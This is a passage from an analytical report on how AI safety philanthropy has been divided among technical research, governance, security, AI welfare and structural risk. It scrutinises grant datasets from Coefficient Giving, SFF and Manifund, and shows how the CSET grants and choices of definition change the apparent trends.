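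Berger, the funder's chief executive, largely confirms the staffing problem. A search for a senior technical hire failed in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, the previous head of technical grants, moved to tracking AI progress, and Favaloro took over late that year. In March 2025, Berger thought that technical spending had been too slow, but he gave a second reason for it: disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved.

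The second reason, disappointment with past results, meant that the funder expected less from additional grants, and it would probably have kept spending low even with a full team. Berger now thinks the funder was too slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more productive. The fall in spending was therefore due partly to staffing and partly to a temporary loss of enthusiasm for technical work.

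In early 2025, Coefficient Giving opened a call for technical proposals, aiming to give out at least $40 million, and simplified its approvals for that call. Its technical giving more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Such a quick recovery suggests that the money was already available but there were too few people to spend it. Coefficient Giving also credits more capable models, which gave researchers something realistic to experiment on.

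The governance team was also short of staff. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for governance proposals in early 2026, partly to give grantmakers time to look for projects themselves. A former member of the team recalls regularly seeing promising proposals wait too long, or fail, because nobody had time to assess them. The same person roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full-time. With so few grantmakers, a couple of hires or resignations on one team could shift funding shares across the whole field by several percentage points.

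### The dataset behind the 46-fold rise

The governance figures come from a history of AI safety that one person compiled and posted online in July 2026. It lists 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, with the year, the organisation or person involved, the line of work, the type of event, any amount of money, a source and the compiler's confidence for each. The compiler matched the events with counts of research papers to see whether money or scientific attention came first.

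According to the dataset, governance received the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

| 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 10.3 | 18.4 |

Governance received $18.4 million in 2023, 46 times the earlier figure of $0.4 million. Technical safety received $24.6 million that year, so governance made up 43% of the two combined. Their total of $43.0 million is close to the $46 million that the dataset lists for all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2023, so the series probably covers only that funder.

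The compiler warns that the dataset contains several kinds of money that shouldn't be added together, including grants, donors' yearly totals, venture capital and pledges. Open Philanthropy's individual grants in the dataset add up to $176.8 million, while its yearly totals add up to $304.5 million. The compiler also warns that the number of events in a category reflects how much work went into collecting them, and that the $28 million recorded for Open Philanthropy in 2024 comes from a different method than the figures for earlier years. The apparent 39% drop from $46 million in 2023 may therefore be entirely due to the change of method.

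The dataset also has only 79 grant entries for two decades of funding by every kind of funder, fewer than half the number of technical grants Coefficient Giving made in 2025. Government bodies account for about $339 million of the $763.6 million in those entries, and some of the largest items are programme budgets rather than grants. Field-building is the biggest category, at $326.1 million, largely because the compiler put big government programmes there. The dataset is therefore useful as a timeline, but shares calculated from it would mostly reflect a few national budgets.

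It also contains some easily checked errors, such as listing the 2016 grant to launch CHAI as two years long when Open Philanthropy itself recorded it as five.

The 46-fold rise starts from such a small figure that one missing grant would change the result greatly. If the compiler missed a $400,000 governance grant in 2018, the true rise is 23-fold. Open Philanthropy has published rough guesses of how much of each early grant supported governance. By those guesses, three of its 2018 grants were more than 90% governance, and several others were partly governance.

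The result depends heavily on the choice of 2018 as the starting year. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and guessed that governance accounted for between 35% and 90% of the grant, or $10.5 million to $27 million. On that guess, governance funding in 2023 was at most 1.8 times as high as in 2017, and may have been lower. However, most analysts would probably classify the grant as technical, because OpenAI's main work was technical.

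### The grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

The series has no figure for 2019, although the dataset's compiler knew about a grant from that year and describes it as the period's biggest governance grant. That January, Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET, which advises the US government on technology and national security. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the grant was large compared with the funder's other individual grants at the time.

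Two more grants followed in 2021. Good Ventures records $8 million for general support in January, and its *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records $38,920,000 over three years. The three grants total $101.9 million.

The dataset's governance figure for 2021 is $3.6 million, which is less than half of the January grant and less than a tenth of the August grant, so it can't include either. Both grants fall within the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, and Good Ventures shows that label on the August grant in its database, so the funder's labels don't explain the omission. The gap is hard to spot because the dataset has no column for recipients.

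Sources differ on the size of the August grant. An article on CSET's website puts it at $42 million, about 8% more than the funder's record. The article says the grant brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million, which would be true with either figure. The funder's record gives an exact amount and is the better source.

The table adds the three grants to the dataset's series in two ways. The first counts each grant in the year it was awarded, and the second spreads it evenly over the grant's length. The $8 million grant has no stated length, so both versions count it in 2021. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

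| Year | Dataset's governance series | With CSET, by award date | With CSET, spread over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2019 | – | at least 55.0 | at least 11.0 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 42.4 |

Governance funding peaked in 2019 when grants are counted by award date. The 2023 total was a third as large, so the sharp rise after ChatGPT was a partial recovery. Spreading the grants out over time instead shows steady growth, with governance funding rising 3.4-fold between 2020 and 2023, compared with 12-fold in the original series.

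Award dates are a better guide to priorities, but the spread figures help explain why people in the field may have felt governance was growing. CSET had money to spend every year, and other policy groups were also getting more.

### Governance's share in 2021

A share also needs a total for 2021, and the dataset gives $81.7 million for Open Philanthropy. Unfortunately, the compiler describes this as funding for technical safety in one place and as the funder's full yearly total in another. The results for both readings are:

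| What the $81.7 million covers | Governance share without the CSET grants | Governance share with them |
|---|---|---|
| All AI safety grants | 10% | 62% |
| Technical grants only | 4% | 38% |

In the top row, the $81.7 million includes the CSET grants, so removing them lowers the total to $34.8 million, of which $3.6 million went to governance. In the bottom row, governance money is in addition to the $81.7 million.

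The top row is more likely to be right. In the October 2024 count, technical funding peaked in 2022, at $62.1 million plus whatever evaluations received. A 2021 total of $81.7 million would fit that peak only if evaluations received more than $19.6 million in 2022, before the large call for benchmarks.

In the comparison with 2023, governance's share appears to have risen from 4% or 10% to 43% if CSET is excluded. If CSET is included, the share either fell from 62% to 43% or rose from 38% to 43%.

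Even the 43% share for governance in 2023 is doubtful. The dataset records $24.6 million in technical funding that year, but the October 2024 count, which used a broader definition, was $43.4 million excluding evaluations. With the larger figure, governance's share was 30%.

Averaging 2021 and 2022, as suggested earlier, keeps one exceptional year from deciding the comparison. Using the October 2024 count's technical figure for 2022 gives governance 39% of the two years' money if the $81.7 million covers everything, or 30% if it covers only technical grants. The 2023 share was between 30% and 43%. These numbers come from two sources with different definitions, and they are consistent with a modest rise, a modest fall or no change. They don't support a shift in governance from a small part of the portfolio to a large one.

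Nearly all of the apparent shift depends on whether an analyst counts two grants to one think tank, CSET. Without them, the same calculation puts governance at 13% or 9% in 2021 and 2022, which would make the 2023 share look at least twice as large, and possibly much larger.

There is a case for leaving out the CSET grants, because CSET is a single institution that Open Philanthropy helped create, and very large grants can obscure how a funder spends the rest of its money. Without CSET, governance funding grew quickly from 2020 to 2023, which suggests that the funder was supporting more policy work by other groups. An analyst who wants to know whether the funder's typical governance grantee had more money might reasonably exclude CSET, but would also have to exclude the largest technical grants to keep the comparison fair.

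The strongest reason to include CSET is the funder's own explanation of the grant. In 2019, Open Philanthropy argued that good advice to policymakers was among the most promising ways to reduce the risks from advanced AI. It gave CSET another $46.9 million in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Governance was already a major priority by then, at least by grant size.

The kind of governance work the funder wanted may have changed. The 2019 grant page includes a concern that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and even harmful. By March 2025, Berger was calling the lack of progress on AI safety policy in 2024 disappointing, citing, among other examples, the veto of a California bill that would have required developers to assess risks. A move from advice to support for new laws would be an important change, but it wouldn't show up in the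 total for governance grants.

CSET could also fit under structural risk. The 2019 grant page lists accidents, deliberate misuse and "emergent effects", such as arms races between countries. No single risk is clearly the main one, so the grant counts as governance under the codebook. An analyst who focused on the arms races could count $101.9 million, all of it from before 2022, as structural risk, and then find that funding for that newer category had shrunk.

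### Five totals for 2024

For 2024 there are at least five figures for what the funder gave, and the largest is six times the smallest.

| Total ($ million) | Source | Work included | Grants included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | Technical, with evaluations and some field-building | Public by late October 2024 |
| 46 | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety | Whole year, from the funder |
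| About 50 | Berger | Technical safety research | Whole year, from the funder |
| 63.6 | McAleese | Risks from advanced AI, not only technical | Public by January 2025 |
| 168 | Coefficient Giving | Technical safety, security and field-building | Whole year, from the funder |

The $46 million and $50 million figures are probably the same total, differing only because of a correction or rounding. The $28 million figure is lower mainly because it stops in October and covers only grants that were already public. Scaling it up to a full year gives about $34 million, which is still at least $12 million below the other two.

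Other donors' money may account for part of that gap. Berger says the old database generally left out grants that the funder advised for anyone except Good Ventures. Those other donors provided about 15% of the money the funder raised or directed across all causes in 2024. He also said the database was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of the funder's work.

McAleese's $63.6 million figure covers more kinds of work than the technical totals but, as noted earlier, is probably far too low. The $168 million figure is much larger mostly because it includes field-building, much of which was previously labeled capacity-building.

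Subtracting a technical total from McAleese's total does not give a sound estimate of governance funding in 2024, because the totals cover different grants at different dates and some of the remainder may be field-building. The result also varies widely with the technical total used. Subtracting $28 million leaves $35.6 million for governance, or 56% of McAleese's total, while subtracting $50 million leaves $13.6 million, or 21%.

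A safer calculation uses the funder's own figures. If the $46 million for technical safety is part of the $168 million, it made up 27% of that total in 2024, and the other $122 million went to security and field-building. Most of that was probably for field-building, since Berger says that in recent years nobody at the funder had clear responsibility for protecting AI models from theft.

### The growth in 2025 and 2026

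In 2025, technical safety grew much faster than everything else in that total:

| | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 46 | 157 | ×3.4 |
| Security and field-building | 122 | 194 | ×1.6 |
| Total | 168 | 351 | ×2.1 |

Technical safety's share rose from 27% to 45% between these two years, and it received 61% of the new money. By the funder's own figures, its funding moved towards technical research. The two technical figures come from the chief executive's letter and the two totals from a later post, so the definitions may not match perfectly. For example, the total could include technical projects that the field-building team funded. But the definitions would have to differ a lot to reverse an 18-point rise.

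Technical funding in 2025 was also about two and a half times the 2022 figure from the October 2024 count, so the fall in between was temporary.

These shares don't show how governance funding changed. Coefficient Giving describes the $168 million and $351 million as its "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". Berger's review of 2024 listed governance and policy as a separate team from both technical safety and capacity building, so the totals appear to exclude governance.

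Coefficient Giving's AI safety totals probably exclude governance, but there is some evidence that they include it. To illustrate how its grantees are growing, the funder mentions a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. Berger had discussed Epoch as part of the governance team's work, and one of the two people who recommended the new grant was Luke Muehlhauser, whom Open Philanthropy names as the investigator of the August 2021 grant to CSET. The funder may be using "AI safety" loosely and counting governance in its totals, or it may just have chosen a good example from another team.

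Public records don't show whether the funder's $351 million includes governance either. Manifund put the funder's 2025 AI safety giving at $400 million in one version of its bulletin and $409 million in another. Those figures are $49 million and $58 million higher than the funder's. If the $351 million excludes governance, governance could explain some of the difference, and the rest could be work that isn't about AI, such as biosecurity careers. Governance would then have received less than the full difference, but only if the public record is complete.

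The public list of Coefficient Giving's grants is almost certainly incomplete. Manifund counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025, while the funder says it made more than 200 in technical safety alone. That would leave at most 25 grants for security, field-building and governance combined. Either many grants are missing from the list or the funder has merged some into single entries.

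The known governance grants for 2025 are fairly small. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11,510,081 over two years for a think tank that works on AI standards, the governance of computing power and international agreements. Its *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* records two grants totaling $2,995,207 to an AI governance research group. The GovAI entry starts with the label "Global Catastrophic Risks", although its description puts the work in the AI focus area. An analyst who kept only entries that start with the main AI fund's name would therefore miss about a fifth of the combined $14.5 million. An equal split of the large FAR.AI grant could add as much as $14.3 million, bringing the total to $28.8 million.

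If governance funding had kept its 2023 ratio to technical funding, the $157 million for technical safety would imply $117 million for governance, or $67 million with the broader definition of technical work. The governance grants above total less than half of the lower figure. The list is partial, and policy grants are more likely than most to be missing from the record. Still, unless a lot of governance money is unpublished or uncounted, governance's share probably fell in 2025.

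Growth in 2026 has been even faster. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion by the end of the year. Few people expected this, even at the funder. In a March letter, the chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later.

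Coefficient Giving hasn't published separate 2026 totals for technical research or governance. Most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so a few decisions will have a disproportionate effect on each category's share. The largest grants it has announced, to Resolution and Redwood Research, are both technical. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, which counts as field-building.

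The grant to Epoch is the hardest of the large grants to classify. It provides $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder gave Epoch over the previous four, and will pay for benchmarks, data and new work on the economics of AI. Under the codebook, data on AI trends counts as "other" and benchmarks count as technical. If the grant were classified by the team that used to handle Epoch's funding, it would count as governance. Because it is almost five times as large as the 2025 grants to GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy combined, governance funding could then appear to rise sharply in 2026 even if groups that work on laws or policies received no increase.

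The funder may also soon spend more on policy in the ordinary sense. It has hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, and says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. If a shortage of grantmakers has limited governance grants, as it once limited technical research grants, governance's share could rise over the next year or two simply because the funder has more people to make them.

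## Security, AI welfare and structural risk

Grantmaking in the other three newer categories is less well documented than in governance. An analyst has to calculate each figure from individual grants, and most of the usable grants date from 2025 or later. For security and structural risk, the choice of definition can also change the total more than tenfold.

### Security

People use "security" for at least four kinds of work: protecting AI models from theft and tampering, building defences against attacks made with AI, testing whether models could help an attacker, and AI safety in general under a newer name. The choice of meaning strongly affects how many of the AI Safety Fund's 2025 grants count as security work. The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, after calls for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic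 content.

| What counts as security | Projects that fit | Share of the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft and tampering | None | 0% |
| Building defences against AI-enabled attacks | California Institute of Technology | 9% |
| Any work on cyber or biological attacks, including tests | California Institute of Technology, Faculty AI, Morgan State University, Nemesys Insights, SecureBio, University of Illinois | 55% |
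| AI safety under another name | All 11 | 100% |

Most of the cyber and biological projects are tests. The University of Illinois, for example, is evaluating the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. FutureHouse's benchmarks for AI-designed experiments may also concern biological risks, but the project's title doesn't mention a threat. Including them would raise the third row to 64%.

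Under the codebook above, tests of what models can do count as technical work, so nine of the projects are technical and one is security. The remaining project, a University of Toronto study of how AI agents use sanctions to regulate one another, probably counts as structural risk because it concerns cooperation between AI systems. The fund therefore paid mostly for technical research, although it had asked for proposals on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

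If the $5 million had been split equally, each project would have received about $455,000. Roughly that much would count as security funding under the codebook, and anywhere from none to all of the $5 million would count under the other definitions. The actual split is unpublished and may be very uneven. The fund started in late 2023, so it has no earlier year for comparison.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grant amounts but rarely specific purposes, since nearly every entry is for general support. Six recipients have "secure" or "security" in their names, and they received $4.58 million in total, or 13% of the round. About half of that went to SecureDNA ($1.5 million) and SecureBio ($754,000), which work on biological threats. The Secure AI Project works on AI legislation, and the Civic AI Security Program builds demonstrations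 of what AI can do. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received $1.02 million, which could have paid for research on protecting models or for policy advice.

The best figure for security in SFF's 2025 round is therefore the $2.25 million for biological defence, or 6.6% of the money. The figure is reliable, but some of the work it funds has little to do with AI. For example, SecureDNA screens orders for synthetic DNA, which is useful whether or not an attacker had help from an AI model.

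Hardware grants are also hard to classify. In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a separate round for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are controls built into AI chips. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the round at $4.1 million. The codebook treats tools for checking compliance as governance, but an analyst who classed tamper-resistant chips as security would add more money to the security category than SFF gave to biological defence in 2025.

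Sorting by name can shift much larger sums between categories. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, which Manifund describes as a pooled fund of over £27 million, pays for alignment research, but sorting by the institution's name would record it as a large new security programme. In October 2026, the chip company Nvidia committed computing time valued at $250 million over five years to British research on "agentic AI safety and security". That phrase covers at least two of the five categories, and the gift isn't cash, so Manifund leaves it out of its main list.

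The same mistake can also create a false decline. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $101.9 million before 2022, and a keyword search would count all of it as security funding. No later grant to a recipient with "security" in its name comes close to that amount, so the search would show security funding falling sharply just as funders began to talk about security more.

Biosecurity is the largest sum an analyst could include or leave out. In a message published in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team said it expected to direct more than $100 million in 2026. Its call for proposals covers work on AI and biology, protective equipment, clean air and general biosecurity policy. Counting the whole programme would make security one of the largest of the newer categories. It would also raise the base-year total, because the team has made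 hundreds of millions of dollars in grants over its lifetime. Only the AI-related part belongs in a count of AI safety grants, and the message doesn't give the size of that part.

No usable total exists for funding to protect model weights in any year, because Coefficient Giving's published total also covers technical safety and field-building. Nobody at the funder has been clearly responsible for this work in recent years, so funding probably started very low, and a few grants would be enough to multiply it several times. The records more clearly show that funders now pay for many tests of whether AI can help with cyber and biological attacks. In a five-category count, those tests increase the technical share.

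### AI welfare

AI welfare is easier to define, since it covers only possible harm to the AI itself, but itemised grants for it are very hard to find. None of SFF's 2025 entries lists it as a purpose, though two recipients do related work. Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigation Team, which has studied consciousness in AI systems among many other questions, received $166,000. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), which tries to make AI models more considerate of animals and other non-humans, received $83,000.

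Two Manifund regrantors also gave CaML $30,000 in November 2025 for a project called "AGI alignment to nonhumans". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The codebook counts this work as technical because it is mainly about how AI treats others.

| Record | Strict count | Widest count | Widest count as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2025 round | $0 | $249,000 | 0.7% |
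| Manifund regranting, 2025 cycle | $0 | $30,000 | 1.5% |

The strict count is zero because neither list includes a grant with the stated purpose of improving the welfare of AI systems. The widest count includes all the money for both groups, although Rethink Priorities' team surely spent some of its grant on other subjects. These figures are fairly reliable for the two lists, but they are weak evidence about the field because the funders with a declared interest in AI welfare publish less.

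Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, may even have moved the other way. In 2024 its main source of money, Good Ventures, stopped funding several smaller causes, reportedly including digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests. Coefficient Giving could still recommend such grants to other donors, but its old database generally left out their giving. A fall to zero in the public list after 2024 would therefore show that Good Ventures had withdrawn, but might miss any funding that replaced its grants.

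Longview Philanthropy has a private fund for this work but hasn't disclosed its size. It has called the fund both the Digital Minds Fund and the Digital Sentience Fund. According to Manifund, there is no live page under either name, and the link from Longview's AI page is broken. Longview opens its private funds to donors who give more than $100,000, so three such donors would make the fund larger than the broadest estimate of SFF's total grants.

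Macroscopic, formerly Polaris Ventures, also lists AI welfare among its interests. Manifund estimates that it gave $30 million to AI safety in 2025. For 2026, Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas, which also include animal welfare and democracy. Its individual grants range from $100,000 to $15 million, so a single grant could exceed the combined total of all itemised AI welfare grants in the other records. But its only named AI programme is in governance. It is also collaborating on a call for proposals, worth around $10 million, on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*).

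AI welfare's share of funding is small even on a generous guess. If a fifth of Macroscopic's $30 million had gone to AI welfare in 2025, that would be $6 million. Macroscopic and the four funders compared at the start gave a total of about $535 million that year, by Manifund's figures, so the share would be 1.1%. Longview's fund would add something, but it would have to be several times larger than $6 million to bring the share to 5%.

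A small category such as AI welfare can grow many times over and still receive a small share of funding. Suppose it received $50,000 of the field's $100 million in 2021 and $5 million of $500 million in 2025. Its funding would have grown 100-fold, while its share would have risen from 0.05% to 1%. The multiple is large because the 2021 amount was so small. One missing early grant could halve it, as with the 46-fold rise in governance, but wouldn't change the 2025 share.

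There is no itemised total for AI welfare funding before 2022, but the amount was probably close to zero. Funding has therefore likely grown many times over since 2021, though the increase is almost impossible to measure. In the public lists, AI welfare's share of funding is no higher than about 1.5%.

### SFF's tracks and structural risk

SFF's recent results look like strong evidence of a move towards structural risk. Since 2024, SFF has divided its evaluators, called recommenders, into Main, Freedom and Fairness Tracks. It attributes part of each grant to each track and part to a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated evaluator that averages the real ones. The table shows its main round each year, in millions of dollars.

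| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 11.78 | 14.97 | 13.49 |
| Freedom Track | 3.37 | 13.99 | 31.22 |
| Fairness Track | 2.50 | 1.80 | 8.02 |
| Synthetic mean recommender | 1.75 | 3.58 | 10.40 |
| Total | 19.39 | 34.33 | 63.13 |
| Freedom Track's share | 17% | 41% | 49% |

The Freedom Track's brief concerns structural risk. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, describes its focus as how to avoid concentrations of authority and how AI can strengthen people's freedom. The Fairness Track focuses on how AI can empower people who have little power, which includes resisting monopolies. The two tracks together account for $39.24 million in 2026, or 62% of the round, but this total doesn't establish that most of SFF's money now goes to structural risk.

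A track at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes what SFF asked the evaluators to care about. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that people tend to associate fairness with the left and freedom with the right, so each value might lose out if every evaluator had to agree on it. SFF therefore gave each value its own evaluators. Applicants can flag their proposals for a track, but evaluators in all three tracks can fund any eligible application.

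How SFF sets grant amounts also weakens the connection between track and topic. Each evaluator estimates how much good an extra dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly that benefit falls as the applicant receives more. The funder makes similar estimates of how much money to entrust to each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the funder can adjust the result. A track's total can rise because its evaluators found better projects, they were more willing to spend, or the funder trusted them more.

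In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that evaluators had crossed track boundaries so much that the distinctions had become less meaningful. Its figures confirm this. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, but applications flagged for freedom, including those also flagged for fairness, received $11.82 million from all tracks combined. At least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money therefore went to applicants who hadn't claimed to be working on freedom. Applications flagged for neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million, more than half of the round.

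Evaluators also have little time to apply a brief closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who served on the Freedom Track in 2025, could not seriously investigate all the promising applications. He writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable" (Mowshowitz, 2025).

### What the Freedom Track paid for

The 2025 list shows how much each track recommended for each organisation. The ten organisations below received the most from the Freedom Track, $6.99 million in total, or half of the track's money. Since almost every grant is general support, the table lists each recipient's main activity around that time.

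| Recipient | From the Freedom Track | Main activity | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,561,000 | Campaigning to halt the development of superintelligence | Governance |
| PIBBSS | $1,002,000 | Research fellowships | Field-building |
| RAND, Technology and Security Policy Center | $749,000 | Policy research | Governance |
| ACS Research | $689,000 | How people and AI systems interact, including gradual loss of human influence | Structural risk |
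| AI Policy Institute | $584,000 | Polling and advocacy | Governance |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $538,000 | Policy research | Governance |
| Medronho | $527,000 | Unclear from the entry | Unallocated |
| Encode | $504,000 | Advocacy for AI laws | Governance |
| Palisade Research | $441,000 | Tests and demonstrations of dangerous AI behaviour | Technical |
| CivAI | $391,000 | Demonstrations for officials and the public | Other |

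Structural risk accounts for 10% of the money in this sample, and governance for 56%. If Medronho's work turned out to be structural, structural risk's share would be 17%. Several of the policy groups probably also worry about concentrated power, but grants for general support don't show this.

The sample leans towards large grants, and some of the labels are debatable. MIRI spent most of its history on technical research before turning to public campaigning in 2024, so a coder using an old description would move $1.56 million from governance to technical. No likely relabelling would make structural risk the main category. MIRI received 97% of its recommendation from the Freedom Track's evaluators, although its central concern is that people will lose control of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows a similar mismatch for a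 project called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", which received all of its $135,000 from the Freedom Track.

The Fairness Track follows the same pattern. Its largest recommendation in 2025 was $318,000 for GovAI, a governance group. FAR.AI, mainly a technical organisation, received as much from the track as a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell did.

Classifying the whole 2025 list by recipient gives a much lower total for structural risk than adding up the tracks. ACS Research, the AI & Democracy Foundation and Forethought, which studies how to manage the transition to very advanced AI, received $1.0 million between them. The total rises to $2.1 million if it also includes the Oxford China Policy Lab (relations between great powers), the Center on Long-Term Risk (conflict between AI systems), the Plurality Institute (collective decision-making) and Modeling Cooperation (AI races).

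| Method, SFF's 2025 round | Structural risk ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three recipients with the clearest focus | 1.0 | 3% |
| Seven recipients | 2.1 | 6% |
| Freedom and Fairness Tracks added together | 15.8 | 46% |

The 3% to 6% range is a rough estimate because it is based on what organisations mostly do. Still, the tracks overstate structural risk at least sevenfold, even against the broader count.

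A volunteer has also sorted the 2025 grants by cause. AI accounts for $29.4 million, or 86%, and biological risks for $2.6 million. The AI estimate is the midpoint of a range from $28.2 million, which excludes organisations with mixed work, to $30.6 million, which includes them in full. Because this count doesn't divide AI into categories, it can't show whether AI safety grants broadened. The volunteer has the impression that SFF used to spread its money over more causes, such as nuclear war and resilience to disasters, but provides no matching count for earlier years. If so, SFF's grantmaking as a whole became narrower even if its AI grants became more varied.

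### Comparing SFF with earlier years

The tracks didn't exist before 2024, so they can't be used for comparison with 2021 or 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements give totals by round, which add up to $19.4 million for 2021 and $18.1 million for 2022. The 2025 total was about 80% higher than the 2021 total. Finding out which categories grew as fast as the total would require classifying every recipient in the old rounds as well.

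SFF's announcements add up to $42.3 million for 2023, but its homepage shows $33 million, probably because the homepage leaves out $9.62 million in grants that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised and SFF included in its announcement at Tallinn's request. For 2024, the hardware round explains only part of the gap noted earlier between SFF's main round and its annual total. SFF also made grants that year through a committee that didn't take applications, and recommended further funding after the main round.

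The growth in 2026 came from a new donor. Manifund reports that Tallinn funded $34.10 million of SFF's main round, slightly less than the year before, and that Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, added $29.03 million. Moskovitz's money can now appear under either Coefficient Giving or SFF, so a change in either funder's mix of grants could come from his choice of channel.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's expectations for its 2026 tracks were also far off. It planned $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track and expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million. The Freedom Track recommended almost eight times the top of its range. The totals by track don't show whether Moskovitz's money caused this.

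The published results also leave out some applications that the evaluators recommended, according to the chief executive of the company that runs SFF's process. The company has said that it doesn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. This rule is more likely to exclude campaigns than laboratory research, so it could lower governance's share of the final list.

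### Power, jobs and gradual loss of influence

Manifund's regrantors put a larger proportion of their money into structural risk than SFF did. In the 2025 cycle, they gave $365,000 to Forethought and $100,000 to a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence little by little as AI takes over more of the economy and government. Together, these make up 23% of the $2.0 million that regrantors gave. They gave another $80,000 to research on "acausal" interactions, in which AI systems that can't communicate still influence one another's choices by predicting them. Counting that as research on cooperation raises the share to 27%.

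This share is uncertain because it depends partly on how grants to one organisation, Forethought, are classified. Five regrantors gave to Forethought, all in February 2026, and without those grants the share would be about 11%. The regrantors' reasons don't clearly point to structural risk. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000, praised Forethought's "high-level strategic thinking", and Ethan Perez, who gave $100,000, said that it had influenced his own safety research. A coder who followed these reasons strictly might classify the grants as "other". Regranting began in 2023, so there is again no figure for the years before 2022.

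Some newer calls for proposals mention structural risk more directly, but they describe only what funders intend to support. Astralis is running a call with Macroscopic that closed in October 2026, with most grants expected to be between $100,000 and $2 million. It covers increasing the leverage of smaller countries and helping the great powers coordinate. Much of that is governance by kind of work, and the codebook would count a grant as structural risk only if its description named the balance of power as the main risk.

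The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* (2026) cites the concentration of computing power, talent and decision-making as its reason for funding a network of research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. It offers grants, office space and computing time for AI-based science and safety projects. A coder who classified projects by the funder's reason would count them all as structural risk, including research unrelated to power. Because the grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, this choice would hardly affect the field's funding totals, but it would affect a count of grants by category.

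Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on global health and transformative AI could be much larger. The funder expects to allocate $10 million to $30 million, according to *Funding Opportunity*, a notice from Arizona State University to its researchers. The call covers how poorer countries could adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets, and how spending on global health should change. It excludes projects that simply use AI to improve health. Applications closed in August 2026.

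Even the lower end of that range is almost five times the broader count of structural risk in SFF's 2025 round. But the call also covers clinical trials, regulation and data systems that would help new medicines reach more people. Those projects are meant to spread AI's benefits, so many of them wouldn't count as structural risk under the codebook. If half of the money went to economic disruption, structural risk would gain $5 million to $15 million, at most 1.5% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

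The call's title suggests that the grants are part of the funder's global health work. If so, an analyst who looks only at the Navigating Transformative AI Fund will miss them. To include them, the analyst would have to search Coefficient Giving's other funds for AI-related grants, and do the same for 2021 and 2022, since older grants on automation or economic policy might also have been made outside the AI programme.

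## Unpublished grants and how far they could move the result

A grant can be missing from the public record because its funder hasn't posted it yet, has decided not to post it, or doesn't publish a list of grants. Waiting a year fixes most of the late posting but not the other two problems. In 2026 the missing grants probably differ from the published ones, so leaving them out could skew the result. The largest grants known to be missing are for technical work, and the money least likely ever to appear is political.

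### Grants posted late

Some of the delay is deliberate. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for institutions asks grantees not to discuss a grant publicly until they have been paid and the funder has emailed them to confirm that the grant is public. The newest entries in a copy of Good Ventures' database saved in mid-September 2025 were from June, which suggests a lag of about three months.

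Websites that copy funders' data can add further delay. In February 2026, a reader told Foerster that his combined database showed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's website listed later ones. Foerster fixed the problem the same day.

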